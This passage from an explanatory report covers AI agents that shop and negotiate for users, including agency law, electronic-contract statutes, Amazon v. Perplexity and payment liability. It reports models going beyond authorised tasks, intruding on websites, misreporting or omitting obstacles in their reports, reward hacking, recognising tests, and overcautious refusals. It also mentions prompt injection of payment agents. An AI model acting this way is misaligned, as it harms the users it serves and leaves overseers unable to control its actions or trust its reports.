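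They also point out that an agent can be disloyal for reasons other than money. It might pass over the cheapest record player because another seller has promised to oppose animal cruelty, a value the agent picked up in training. The buyer's agent could likewise choose a builder who uses greener timber but charges $4,000 more. She might approve, but the money is hers, so the agent should tell her about the cheaper quote.

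### What developers tell their models to do

When instructions conflict, the model needs a rule about whose to follow. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. In the February 2025 version, as Riedl and Desai summarise it, the platform's instructions come first, then the developer's, then the user's. Companies that offer an agent usually put their own instructions, hidden from the user, ahead of the user's message in the context window.

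This order makes sense for a shop's own assistant. One of the Model Spec's approved examples is an assistant that declines to discuss a competitor's product and offers to describe the shop's own. But the same rule would let a company secretly instruct a buyer's agent to favour certain sellers. Riedl and Desai therefore want developers to train agents to be loyal to the user, except where that would break the law. Until developers do this, the buyer should ask the provider in writing who pays it, and whether any of those payments depend on which house, lender or builder she chooses.

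According to Riedl and Desai, developers have largely settled on three aims for their models: helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Honesty means giving accurate information, describing the model's abilities correctly, and expressing uncertainty without misleading the user. This definition mostly concerns the user, but third parties need honesty too. A seller needs to know that an agent is acting for someone, and who that person is, to judge whether they can pay. Luna, the agent that runs the San Francisco shop, didn't always tell job applicants that it was an AI.

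In most online shopping, the payment system establishes who is buying. But negotiations can run for weeks before anyone pays, and Riedl and Desai warn that a dishonest user could have an agent make promises and then abandon any that turn out badly. For example, a seller might take a house off the market for a buyer who was never serious.

Developers also want agents to check with the user before important steps. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra fills in routine gaps itself, asks a question when the answer could change the outcome, and carries on with other work while it waits. If the user doesn't reply, it makes sensible assumptions on small matters but waits on "consequential decisions". The buyer would want this, because the agent could choose the time of a viewing without her but could not raise an offer.

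### Do the models follow these rules?

In 2026, developers found serious failures in their own tests. That summer, hundreds of OpenAI's internal agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while working on a cybersecurity test. The Australian government and the United Nations later found that OpenAI's agents had also intruded on their websites, though less extensively, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*.

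OpenAI then built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without the safeguards that OpenAI adds for customers, did so 48 percent of the time. OpenAI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra never did. A house purchase can create similar pressure to depart from instructions. If the buyer asks for a four-bedroom house outside any flood zone for $450,000 and none exists, the agent should tell her so instead of quietly dropping a condition.

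The improvement didn't carry over to the next model. In late September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in some tests the model didn't accurately disclose what it had done, and that it tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back. Digital Trends adds that it sometimes used outside tools and services when this could be risky.

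The same model wrote better than its predecessor, handled complex jobs on its own and gave up less easily. These strengths may be connected to its faults. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between respecting boundaries and persisting when a task gets hard. An agent that keeps going after a permit office rejects its first application is useful, but the same persistence could lead it to sign a form that only the owner may sign.

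OpenAI also paused training of its most capable models and resumed only after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, along with a report on the model's safety tests, *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which has a section on "blocker deception".

GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as intended, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work, according to the system card's summary, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The buyer's agent might, for example, report "title check complete" without mentioning that some of the county's older records were unavailable. She might then buy a house that someone else has a claim on, even though nothing in the report was false.

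The new model also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. This makes its good results weaker evidence, because a model that behaves well when it detects a test might behave differently in a real purchase. It is also a reason to give test failures more weight than successes.

AI models follow instructions more reliably than they used to, but not reliably enough for a long list of conditions. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 followed the instructions in 78.1 percent of particularly difficult prompts, up from 62.5 percent for GPT-6. In TechRadar's *OpenAI says GPT-6.2 is better at following complicated instructions in ChatGPT*, a reporter asked the model to plan five dinners for $65 under several rules, then, without repeating the rules, asked it to change one meal. It changed that meal and kept the rest of the plan. This was a single trial of a task much simpler than buying a house,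 but the buyer will also change one requirement without repeating the others.

Independent tests show large differences between developers. The security firm Gray Swan measured *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits gaps in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. Across 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8 percent of the time, Grok 4.7 50.9 percent and Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8 percent, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which summarises a TechCrunch report. If the buyer asks for three quotes for her extension, an agent that does this might include two from builders who do not intend to take the job. The choice of model therefore matters, and she has reason to check again whenever the provider replaces it, since GPT-6.1 Astra was meant to be an upgrade.

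## When does an AI agent's act count as its user's act?

Suppose a buyer tells her AI agent to spend at most $450,000, but it offers $465,000 for a house and the seller accepts. Courts have spent centuries working out when a human representative's promise binds someone else, but no reported decision appears to involve an AI agent that overspent on a house. Whether the buyer is bound also depends on the state or country, because each has its own formalities for sales of land.

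### How one person can bind another

US courts often follow the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of the case law. In the definition that Riedl and Desai quote from it, agency exists only when a principal and another person both agree that the person will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. That person then owes the principal a duty of loyalty.

*Actual authority* is the power the principal has given, including whatever the representative reasonably understands the task to need. Riedl and Desai give the example of a representative who can spend up to $100 to get a document delivered by 10 a.m. The representative could reasonably choose a $95 courier over a $75 postal service that seems less dependable. Spending $150 would exceed the authority, and the representative might have to pay the extra $50.

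*Apparent authority* protects third parties who can't see the principal's private instructions. It depends on what a third party reasonably infers from the principal's words or conduct. If a company gives someone the title of vice president and a business card, a supplier can usually assume this person may sign a large order. Representatives can't create apparent authority just by claiming it, because the impression has to come from the principal.

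Suppose the buyer had hired a human broker, told the seller "he speaks for me on price", and privately told the broker to stop at $450,000. Under the general rules, the broker's offer of $465,000 could still bind her.

If the broker had no authority of either kind, the seller can still sue the broker for any resulting loss, because people who act for others implicitly promise that they have the authority to do so. If the broker never revealed that they were acting for someone else, the seller can hold them to the contract personally. The buyer can also adopt an unauthorised deal afterwards (*ratification*) by approving it or behaving as if it were hers.

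### Why software doesn't fit the definition

An AI agent can't consent to a legal relationship, owe a duty, pay the extra $50 or give the seller an enforceable promise that it has authority. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, points out that AI agents lack legal personhood, yet in practice their acts either comply with the law or break it. Someone else therefore has to answer for those acts.

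One solution is to treat the software as its user's instrument. A person who sets a program to send a letter on Monday has sent the letter, even if she is asleep at the time. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) notes that in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

Another solution is to treat the company behind the software as the representative, since a company can consent and owe duties. Blycha and colleagues also cite *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a California federal court allowed a claim that a vendor of AI screening software had acted as an employer's agent. That case is about discrimination in hiring, so it is only a loose guide to contracts. But if a court treated the AI provider as the buyer's agent, she might be able to claim the loyalty that a human broker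 could owe her. The provider's terms of service probably deny that relationship.

### Statutes on contracts made by programs

Every US state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute from 1999 that applies when both sides have agreed to deal electronically. It defines an *electronic agent* as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to one without a person's review. Despite the name, an electronic agent isn't an agent in the Restatement's sense.

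Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what they did or reviewed the terms. An electronic agent and a person can form one too. The buyer therefore can't get out of the $465,000 offer just because she never saw it.

Section 14 doesn't settle whose act the offer was. Under section 9, an electronic record or signature belongs to a person if it was that person's act, and the other side can prove this in any way. The official comments describe an electronic agent as a tool and say its user is generally responsible for the results. They also discuss future programs that may learn and act autonomously, and say courts can adapt the definition of an electronic agent to cover them. The federal E-SIGN Act likewise protects contracts made by electronic agents only if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

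UETA's rule on errors, in section 10, covers mistakes people make while dealing with someone else's program, but not mistakes made by their own program, which fall under the ordinary law of mistake. Suppose a buyer types $4,500,000 instead of $450,000 into a seller's automated offer form, and the form gives no chance to correct it. She can cancel if she tells the seller promptly, returns anything she received and takes no benefit from the deal.

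The rule could even work against the buyer. If the seller mistypes a price while negotiating with the buyer's AI agent, the seller may be able to cancel. The agent should therefore repeat the price and ask the seller to confirm it.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a newer text, the Model Law on Automated Contracting, in 2024. It lets the parties agree on how to attribute a system's actions. If they haven't agreed, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system to carry it out. The other party can't rely on an action if the user couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other party knew this or should have known. An offer of $4.65 million for a house listed at $459,000 would probably meet that test, but an offer of $465,000 probably wouldn't, since buyers often bid above the asking price. The model law applies only in countries that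 enact it.

India has a simpler rule. Section 11 of its Information Technology Act 2000 attributes a message to the sender if it came from a system "programmed by or on behalf of" the sender to operate automatically. This fits a script that reorders printer paper, but it is less clear that a buyer has programmed anything when she types a request into a model that another company trained. Until 2022, the Act did not apply to contracts for the sale of land.

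### The extra rules for land

In the United States, a contract to sell land is generally enforceable only against someone who has signed the written contract or a note of its terms. Electronic signatures count, and so can a name typed at the end of an email. If the AI agent merely agreed to $465,000 over the phone, the buyer would usually have a good defence.

Many states, including California and New York, also require a person who signs a land contract for someone else to have written authority to do so. This requirement, often called the *equal dignities rule*, limits apparent authority, because a seller in those states can't simply rely on a broker's title or manner.

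For the closing, the buyer could give someone a *power of attorney*, a document that authorises them to sign for her. The Uniform Power of Attorney Act, which many states have adopted, allows only a "person" to hold that power, a term that includes individuals and companies but not software. Her lawyer could therefore sign the mortgage for her if the lender agreed, but her AI agent could not.

A notary usually has to confirm the identity of whoever signs the mortgage. Most states now allow this by video, but a human still has to appear on screen.

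Licensing law affects the company that supplies the AI agent more than it affects the buyer. States generally require a broker's licence from anyone paid to negotiate property sales for other people. The buyer can negotiate for herself with any software she likes, but a company that charges her for software that negotiates may be doing a broker's work. An unlicensed broker often can't collect a fee and may face penalties. Homa avoids much of this problem by using human brokers. It is less certain how a state would classify a general-purpose assistant that negotiates a house price only because its user asked it to.

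English law makes it harder to buy a house by accident. Under section 2 of the Law of Property (Miscellaneous Provisions) Act 1989, a land contract must contain all the agreed terms in one signed document, or in identical signed copies that the parties exchange. Until then either side can normally withdraw, so an accepted offer of £465,000 would not bind either of them. The later transfer needs a deed signed in front of a witness. A power of attorney must also be created by deed.

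English courts can still interpret "signature" broadly. In *Neocleous v. Rees* (2019), a solicitor's email program automatically added his name and contact details to a message about a sale of land. The court accepted this as a signature, partly because someone had deliberately set up the footer. A person can also sign an English land contract for someone else without written authority, so a seller there wouldn't face the obstacle that exists in California.

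### Does the $465,000 offer bind the buyer?

In the United States, much depends on how the AI agent made the offer.

| What happened | Does it bind her? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| She approved the offer on her screen without reading the price | Almost certainly | A signature generally binds people who didn't read what they signed |
| The AI agent signed through her e-signature account | Possibly | Courts haven't settled whether this is her signature |
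| The AI agent emailed a price, with a contract to follow | Usually not | Both sides still expect to sign a contract |
| The AI agent signed, but the seller knew her limit | Probably not | The seller couldn't reasonably rely on the offer |
| She learned of the price and then paid the deposit | Probably | Her conduct adopts the deal |

The case is difficult if she gave the AI agent the login to her e-signature account so that it could move quickly, and the seller didn't know about the $450,000 limit.

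If a California court treated the AI agent like a human representative, she would have a strong defence. Her only written instruction authorised offers up to $450,000, so the AI agent had no written authority to sign at $465,000. In a state without the equal dignities rule, she could still lose if she had led the seller to believe that the AI agent could make offers for her.

If the court treated the AI agent as a tool, the signature might be the buyer's own. The rule about a representative's written authority wouldn't then help her, because she would need no representative. Her limit would be a private note to herself, like a figure a bidder writes down before an auction and then exceeds. She could therefore be worse off with a tool than with a human representative who ignored her instructions.

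Her best reply is that UETA's definition of an electronic signature requires a person to have made or adopted it "with the intent to sign the record", and she never intended to sign an offer at that price. The seller would answer that she intended the AI agent to sign offers in general and chose to give it her login. A court could reasonably accept either argument, but the seller's seems stronger because the buyer created the risk and was the only one who could have prevented it.

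She should object in writing as soon as she finds out. Continuing with the survey and the mortgage would suggest that she had accepted the deal. She may also be able to withdraw under the contract's conditions, for instance if the survey finds a serious defect before April 20.

A buyer would be much safer keeping the e-signature account out of the AI agent's reach and telling the seller's broker at the start, "My assistant can discuss terms, but only an offer I sign myself binds me." That statement makes it hard for the seller to claim that the agent appeared to have authority. A $450,000 limit in the agent's code would also help, but the seller would not see it.

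### The email approving $4,000 of extra work

In November the builder finds soft ground and emails to ask for $4,000 for deeper foundations. The buyer has told her AI agent to ask her about any extra above $1,000. The agent replies "Approved, please go ahead", and the builder pours the concrete.

This is a contract for building work, so the land rules don't apply, and the buyer's conduct matters more. Suppose she had told the builder to send day-to-day questions to the AI agent's address, and had already paid without complaint for two small changes the agent approved. The builder could reasonably conclude that the agent's approval was enough. The $1,000 limit wouldn't help her unless the builder knew about it.

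Many building contracts require the owner to sign any change to the price. This can protect the owner, but US courts often find that an owner has waived the requirement by ignoring it, for example by paying for earlier unsigned changes. English courts have enforced these clauses more strictly since *Rock Advertising v. MWB* (2018), in which the UK Supreme Court upheld a requirement that changes be in writing and signed.

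Some states protect homeowners by statute. California, for example, requires a signed, written change order before extra work on a home improvement starts. But a builder who starts without one may still recover something for the value of the work, so that the owner doesn't get improvements such as deeper foundations for free.

The buyer therefore probably owes some or all of the $4,000. She would have a better defence if the AI agent had approved something no owner would plausibly want, such as a second set of foundations. The smaller commitment may well be easier to make by accident than the house purchase, because a short email can be enough to make it.

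### *Amazon v. Perplexity*

The most prominent court case on AI agents that shop for people concerns access to a website. Amazon sued Perplexity on November 4, 2025, according to Law360's *Amazon.com Services LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2025). Perplexity makes the browser Comet, which has an AI assistant that can browse and buy from inside a user's Amazon account.

Before Perplexity released Comet, Amazon told the company that its AI products had no permission to use Amazon's store. Perplexity declined to use a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant, according to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law from 1986, and a similar California law.

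On March 9, 2026, a district court granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. It found that Amazon was likely to win because Amazon hadn't authorised the access, whether or not its customers had (Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put the order on hold just over a week later, before it could take effect (Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026).

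The judges seemed unsure how to apply the old statute to the new technology. At the hearing in June, one suggested that the user might be handing Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then used to enter Amazon's computers. Another asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?", according to a news report on Stockopedia.

On August 4 the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction. Its reasoning depended on how the assistant works. According to Cooley, when the user asks for a product, the assistant takes screenshots of the browser on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. The user's computer then carries out those instructions on Amazon. Perplexity's servers don't communicate directly with Amazon's.

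The federal statute applies to "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation. The court called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*) and concluded that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. It also applied the *rule of lenity*, by which courts read unclear criminal statutes in the defendant's favour, and was concerned that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal liability.

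The ruling is a preliminary assessment of Amazon's chances of success on the evidence so far, not a final decision. It covers only the two computer-access statutes, and the judges expressly left open claims in tort, the law of civil wrongs. Cooley adds that the result could differ for an AI agent with more autonomy, or for one whose provider's servers contact the website directly.

The court also noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on McCarthy's article, asks where this leaves those users, since Amazon might bring claims against them if they are the ones who accessed it. The buyer could face a similar problem if she sends her AI agent to a listings website whose terms forbid it.

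The ruling does not decide whether an AI agent's offer binds its user. But if a court applied the same "tool" reasoning to contracts, the seller would have a stronger case for the $465,000.

Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider its August decision, arguing that it weakened website owners' ability to set terms for AI agents (MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*). A software industry association supported the request, saying the ruling made it deeply uncertain when a company is responsible for what its AI agent does (MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI*, 2026). The court refused on September 10 (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

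Amazon then changed its approach. On September 21 it filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted. It had also begun blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, with a message that unauthorised AI agents break the conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, observes that both moves rely more on contract law than on hacking law.

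On November 20 Perplexity asked the district court to dismiss the amended suit. The judge indicated that at least one claim, about actions by Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger (2026), in *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By December 1 the judge had trimmed the suit but allowed claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger (2026), in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). The case is therefore still open, and the Ninth Circuit's reasoning may not protect any version of the assistant that reaches Amazon from Perplexity's own servers.

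### When a program makes a mistaken contract

Even if the law attributes an offer to the buyer, she might not be bound by it if she can prove a mistake. The leading case on mistakes by trading programs is *Quoine v. B2C2*, which Singapore's highest court decided in 2020.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with an automated program. B2C2's programmer had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per unit of ether, another cryptocurrency, to use when the program lacked market data. In April 2017 a fault on Quoine's side cut off that data. The exchange's software then forced two other traders to buy ether from B2C2 at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

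Under Singapore law, a contract can be void if one side was mistaken about an important term and the other side actually knew it. Because a program has no knowledge in the legal sense, the majority looked at the programmer's state of mind from the time he wrote the program until the trades. They found that he hadn't set the fallback price to exploit someone's mistake. They also held that the other traders' mistake was about how the exchange would work, not about the terms of the contracts. The contracts stood, and Quoine had broken its own agreement with B2C2 by cancelling the trades.

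One judge, Lord Mance, dissented. His test was what a reasonable trader would have thought on seeing the trades, and he considered it obvious that something had gone badly wrong.

The majority's approach suits programs that always give the same output for the same input. The programmer typed the number 10, so it makes sense to ask why. In the house purchase, nobody typed $465,000, because the model's developer had never heard of the house, the provider wrote only general instructions, and the buyer asked for something else. Since the same request could produce a different offer on another day, there may be no human decision behind that figure.

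Lord Mance's question is easier to apply because it concerns the price and the circumstances rather than the program's history. US law is already closer to this approach. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a mistaken party may be able to cancel the contract if the other side had reason to know of the mistake, unless the mistaken party bore the risk.

Suppose the buyer's AI agent adds a digit and offers $4,650,000 for the house listed at $459,000. The seller would have good reason to suspect an error, and the buyer could probably cancel. An offer of $465,000 would look like an ordinary competitive bid, so the seller would have little reason to suspect an error. A court might also decide the buyer took the risk of such errors when she let a program bid for her.

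Records could help either side in a way they couldn't in *Quoine*. If the seller also uses an AI agent, and its log contains "this offer is probably a mistake, accept quickly", the buyer would want to use that as evidence. But a court would still have to decide whether the seller knows what its software has written. The log may also be a poor account of why the model accepted.

### Proposals for a clearer legal status

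One group of proposals would change how AI agents behave without changing their status. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe and colleagues argue that developers should design AI agents to refuse to break the law, even on their users' instructions. If the buyer planned to rent out the house, her AI agent would refuse to tell a lender that she will live there, because lying about this to get a cheaper mortgage is fraud.

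However, laws can be vague and sometimes conflict. An overcautious AI agent might refuse a legal request, such as keeping her highest price secret. Kolt, who is sympathetic to the aim of aligning AI with law, warns that existing law wasn't written with highly capable AI agents in mind, and that these agents may come to influence the rules meant to govern them. The proposal also does little to resolve the dispute over the $465,000, since an AI agent can misread a budget without breaking any law.

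Lawmakers could go further and give AI agents limited legal personality, which would let them do some of the things companies can already do, such as own property, make contracts and be sued. The buyer's AI agent might then have to hold insurance or a fund of $20,000, which could cover the $15,000 by which it exceeded her limit.

The main objection is that the company behind the AI agent might use it to avoid liability. If the fund held $20,000 and a mistake cost $60,000, the injured person could lose $40,000 while the company kept its profits. It would also be hard to identify the legal person, because a provider can copy an AI agent a thousand times or replace its model overnight.

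A third proposal, from Blycha and colleagues, is to register AI systems as legal *objects*, each tied to an identified person or company that is responsible for it. Machine-readable legal terms would define what the system may do, and software would check each act against them. That person or company could revoke the system's authority.

This comes closest to solving the buyer's problem. Before accepting $465,000, the seller's software could check the register and find that the AI agent had no authority to offer that much. It would then be hard to argue that the buyer had misled the seller.

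But a register could also reveal her limit. Suppose a seller guesses that it lies between $430,000 and $460,000 and can ask the register whether the AI agent has authority for any amount. The seller could find her limit to within $1,000 by asking five yes-or-no questions, each halving the range. The register should therefore answer only questions about a signed offer that the seller has received, or she should register a separate limit for each house.

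A register also needs someone to run it and most sellers to use it. Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the system as one of its limits and testing it in practice as an open question. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) reviewed the field and found only one formal governance framework written specifically for agentic AI, which Singapore published in January 2026. For now, a clear written notice to the seller and the builder would give the buyer much of the protection of a register without any new law.

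## Who bears the loss when an AI agent makes a wrong purchase or payment?

A user bound by her AI agent's purchase may still be able to pass the loss to someone else. In the United States, her chances depend mainly on what went wrong and how she paid.

Suppose the invented buyer wants to tile the extension's floor herself and lets her agent spend $300 on a tile saw. The order could go wrong in several ways:

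- A thief takes control of the agent and orders a saw for himself.
- The agent misunderstands her. She wants a wet saw, which cools the blade with water, and the agent buys a dry one.
- The agent buys exactly the model she named, but it is a poor saw for the price.

The law puts most of the loss from a thief's payments on banks and merchants, because the customer never authorized the thief to spend her money and a bank can usually detect and absorb fraud better than she can. There is less reason to shift the loss to the shop or bank when her agent misunderstands her, because she chose to let it buy things and neither of them could see her instructions. If the agent understands her but chooses a poor saw, she has no claim unless somebody broke a promise or a duty.

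The boundaries between these cases are open to dispute. A commentary on Mondaq, a website that republishes legal articles, uses the term "misauthorized" for purchases in which the user delegated something but the result falls outside what the user meant. According to the commentary, the parties are likely to argue over whether a given purchase belongs in that group.

The table shows who would probably bear the loss under US rules. It adds two larger payments, a $9,000 stage payment to the builder and a $45,000 deposit, which the buyer would owe if her contract required 10 percent of a $450,000 price.

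| Payment | A thief takes over | The agent misunderstands | The choice is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 saw, credit card | Card issuer or shop | Buyer, unless the shop takes it back | Buyer, unless the shop takes it back |
| $300 saw, debit card | Bank, above the first $50 if she reports it promptly | Buyer, unless the shop takes it back | Buyer, unless the shop takes it back |
| $9,000 stage payment, credit card | Card issuer or merchant | Buyer, unless the builder broke the contract | Buyer, unless the builder broke the contract |
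| $9,000 stage payment, bank transfer | Bank, above the first $50 if she reports it promptly | Buyer, who must recover it from the builder | Buyer |
| $45,000 deposit, wire | Often the buyer | Usually the buyer | Buyer, unless the contract lets her withdraw |

### Debit cards and bank transfers

Regulation E covers most electronic transfers from a consumer's account, including debit card purchases, but not wire transfers. Under BankersOnline's *Part 1005*, a transfer is unauthorised if another person makes it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. This excludes transfers by anyone the consumer gave a card, PIN or other means of access, unless she has told the bank that this person may no longer make transfers.

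The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, publishes an official commentary on the rule. Under its *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, a customer who lets a relative or co-worker make transfers is fully liable if that person goes beyond what she allowed.

The buyer probably can't get her $300 back by arguing that these examples involve people and her agent is software. If the agent is only a tool, she made the payment herself. If the company that provides the agent counts as the other person who made it, she gave that company access. According to another commentary on Mondaq, the dispute between user and bank is therefore largely settled, and the real uncertainty is in disputes between the user and the agent's provider.

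The buyer has much more protection if a thief steals her card or login. eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* limits her loss to $50 if she tells the bank within two business days of learning about the theft, and to $500 if she takes longer. For example, if the thief spends $300 on the day she discovers the theft and takes $9,000 a week later, and she reports both after two weeks, she can lose $500 and the bank bears the other $8,800. But if a theft appears on her bank statement and she doesn't report it within 60 days, she can lose everything the thief takes after that, provided the bank shows that an earlier report would have prevented it.

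The bank normally has ten business days to investigate. It can take up to 45 calendar days if it provisionally returns the money (Consumer Compliance Outlook, *Error Resolution Procedures and Consumer Liability Limits for Unauthorized Electronic Fund Transfers*).

It's less clear who bears the loss if the thief never obtains the login but gets the agent to pay him, for example through prompt injection. The commentary protects a consumer when someone obtains her means of access through fraud or robbery. Here the thief obtained only the payment, and the bank could argue that the buyer's own agent made it. People in the United States who are tricked into sending money often face the same obstacle.

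Regulation E also gives the buyer little protection when a stage payment reaches the right builder too early. Suppose she told the agent to pay $9,000 after the inspection, but it pays when the builder says the inspection is booked. The agent had access to the account and the money went to the person she meant to pay, so she would have to ask the builder to return it or finish the work. If she keeps the building money in an escrow account, which holds funds until certain conditions are met, Regulation E may not apply even to a theft, because the CFPB's commentary excludes escrow accounts set up to ensure the completion of repairs or improvements.

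### Credit cards

Regulation Z, the equivalent rule for credit cards, limits the cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. She owes nothing if a thief orders the saw online with only the card's number and security code, according to the CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*.

The commentary on fraud for credit cards is also broader than the one for bank accounts. It covers a person who obtained the card or "otherwise initiated the transaction" through fraud. The buyer therefore has a better argument if a thief tricks her agent into using her credit card, though the commentary was written with human cardholders in mind.

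If the agent misunderstands a cardholder, the credit card rule starts from the same position as Regulation E, which is that someone who lets another person use her card is liable when that person spends too much. But she can dispute a purchase that she didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. The CFPB's *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution* gives late delivery and the wrong quantity as examples. Her written notice has to reach the issuer within 60 days of the first statement showing the charge. She doesn't have to contact the seller first, and she can withhold the disputed amount while the issuer investigates.

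This rule would help her if the agent ordered a wet saw and a dry one arrived. If the agent ordered a dry saw by mistake, the shop delivered what it had agreed to, and she would have to rely on the shop's returns policy. The rule also doesn't cover complaints about the quality of goods she has accepted.

According to the Mondaq commentary on payment law, a customer who dislikes her agent's choice has a reason to dispute the charge as a delivery problem. If the dispute succeeds, the merchant usually bears the loss. A merchant with too many disputes can also face penalties or lose the ability to accept cards.

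Another part of Regulation Z may be more useful for the $9,000 stage payment. If the builder leaves the foundations half finished, the buyer can raise her claim against the card issuer and withhold payment. She must first have tried in good faith to settle the dispute with the builder. In most cases, the purchase must also exceed $50 and have taken place in her home state or within 100 miles of her address.

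Her claim against the issuer can't exceed what she still owes for that purchase when she first complains. If she has paid off $3,000 of the $9,000 by then, she can withhold at most $6,000. The rule also lets her raise against the issuer only the claims she has against the builder. If the builder did everything the contract required, and her mistake was to use an agent that chose an expensive builder, she has no claim against the issuer under this rule.

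### Wire transfers

Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted in nearly identical form, governs wire transfers. It protects consumers much less than the card rules do, even though consumers use wires for some of their largest payments.

A bank and its customer can agree on a security procedure, such as a password followed by a code sent to her phone. Under the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 4A-202*, a payment order that passes the procedure counts as the customer's own, "whether or not authorized", if the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith. If the buyer's AI agent can read both the password and the code, a thief who takes over the agent can pass the procedure and send himself the $45,000.

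Article 4A has an exception for customers who can prove that the thief got in without help from anyone they trusted with payments and without using information or systems under their control. The buyer would have trouble proving that if the thief got in through her agent, so she might bear the whole $45,000 loss. If the thief had used her credit card instead, she could have lost $50 or nothing.

The money can also go to the wrong account without a takeover, for example if the agent enters the title company's name correctly but copies someone else's account number. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 4-A-207. Misdescription of Beneficiary*, the receiving bank can rely on the number unless it knows that the name and number don't match, and it doesn't have to check whether they do.

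The buyer then doesn't have to pay for the transfer if she proves that the recipient had no right to the money, unless her bank proves she knew in advance that banks might rely on the number alone. Her signature on a form containing that warning is enough proof, and banks commonly include one in their paperwork. If she signed it, her remaining claim is against the recipient. A stranger who received $45,000 by accident may still have it, but a thief has probably moved it.

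She should immediately ask her bank to cancel the wire, because cancelling becomes much harder after the receiving bank has accepted it. LexisNexis' *South Carolina Court Rules On Liability Of Beneficiary's Bank* (2017) describes a company that tried to recover an unauthorised $880,000 wire from the recipient's bank and largely failed.

If a forged email changed both the name and the account number, she could not claim that they didn't match, and Article 4A would treat the payment as one she ordered.

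### The United Kingdom

British law gives more protection to people who send money to a fraudster. Since October 2024, banks have generally had to reimburse consumers who are tricked into making a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The bank can deduct up to £100 and can refuse the claim if the customer was grossly negligent. The sending and receiving banks split the cost equally, which gives the receiving bank a reason to look for accounts that fraudsters use.

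A buyer who personally sent a £45,000 deposit to a thief would therefore normally get at least £44,900 back. It is unclear whether the rules would cover her if the thief had deceived only her AI agent, because they refer to deceived consumers. They also exclude plain mistakes. If the agent mixed up two digits in the account details, her bank would have to make reasonable efforts to recover the money but wouldn't have to refund it.

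Britain also makes a credit card issuer liable alongside the seller for a breach of contract, under section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974. Section 75 has no 100-mile limit, and it still protects customers who have paid off their card. But it covers only items priced above £100 and up to £30,000, so a £9,000 stage payment could fall outside it if the whole extension is priced at £90,000.

### What companies' terms promise

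The law only partly determines who bears the loss, because shops and card issuers can promise customers more than it requires. Target's terms treat purchases made by its AI shopping agent, which is built on Google's Gemini, as "transactions authorized by you". Thubron reports in *Target puts customers on the hook for AI shopping assistant errors* that the company doesn't guarantee the agent will act as customers intend, and makes them responsible for reviewing what it does. A spokesperson said that Target's normal returns policy still applies.

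For a tile saw, the returns policy probably matters more than the wording on the agent's authority, because the buyer can send the dry saw back and lose only some time and perhaps the postage. No such policy exists for foundations or a house deposit.

Card issuers mostly take the same position as Target. In September 2026, Bank of America, Capital One, ING and other banks warned customers to be careful about the permissions they give AI shopping assistants. The banks said customers may have to pay if an assistant they authorised misunderstands them, according to KSL's *Your AI can shop for you*.

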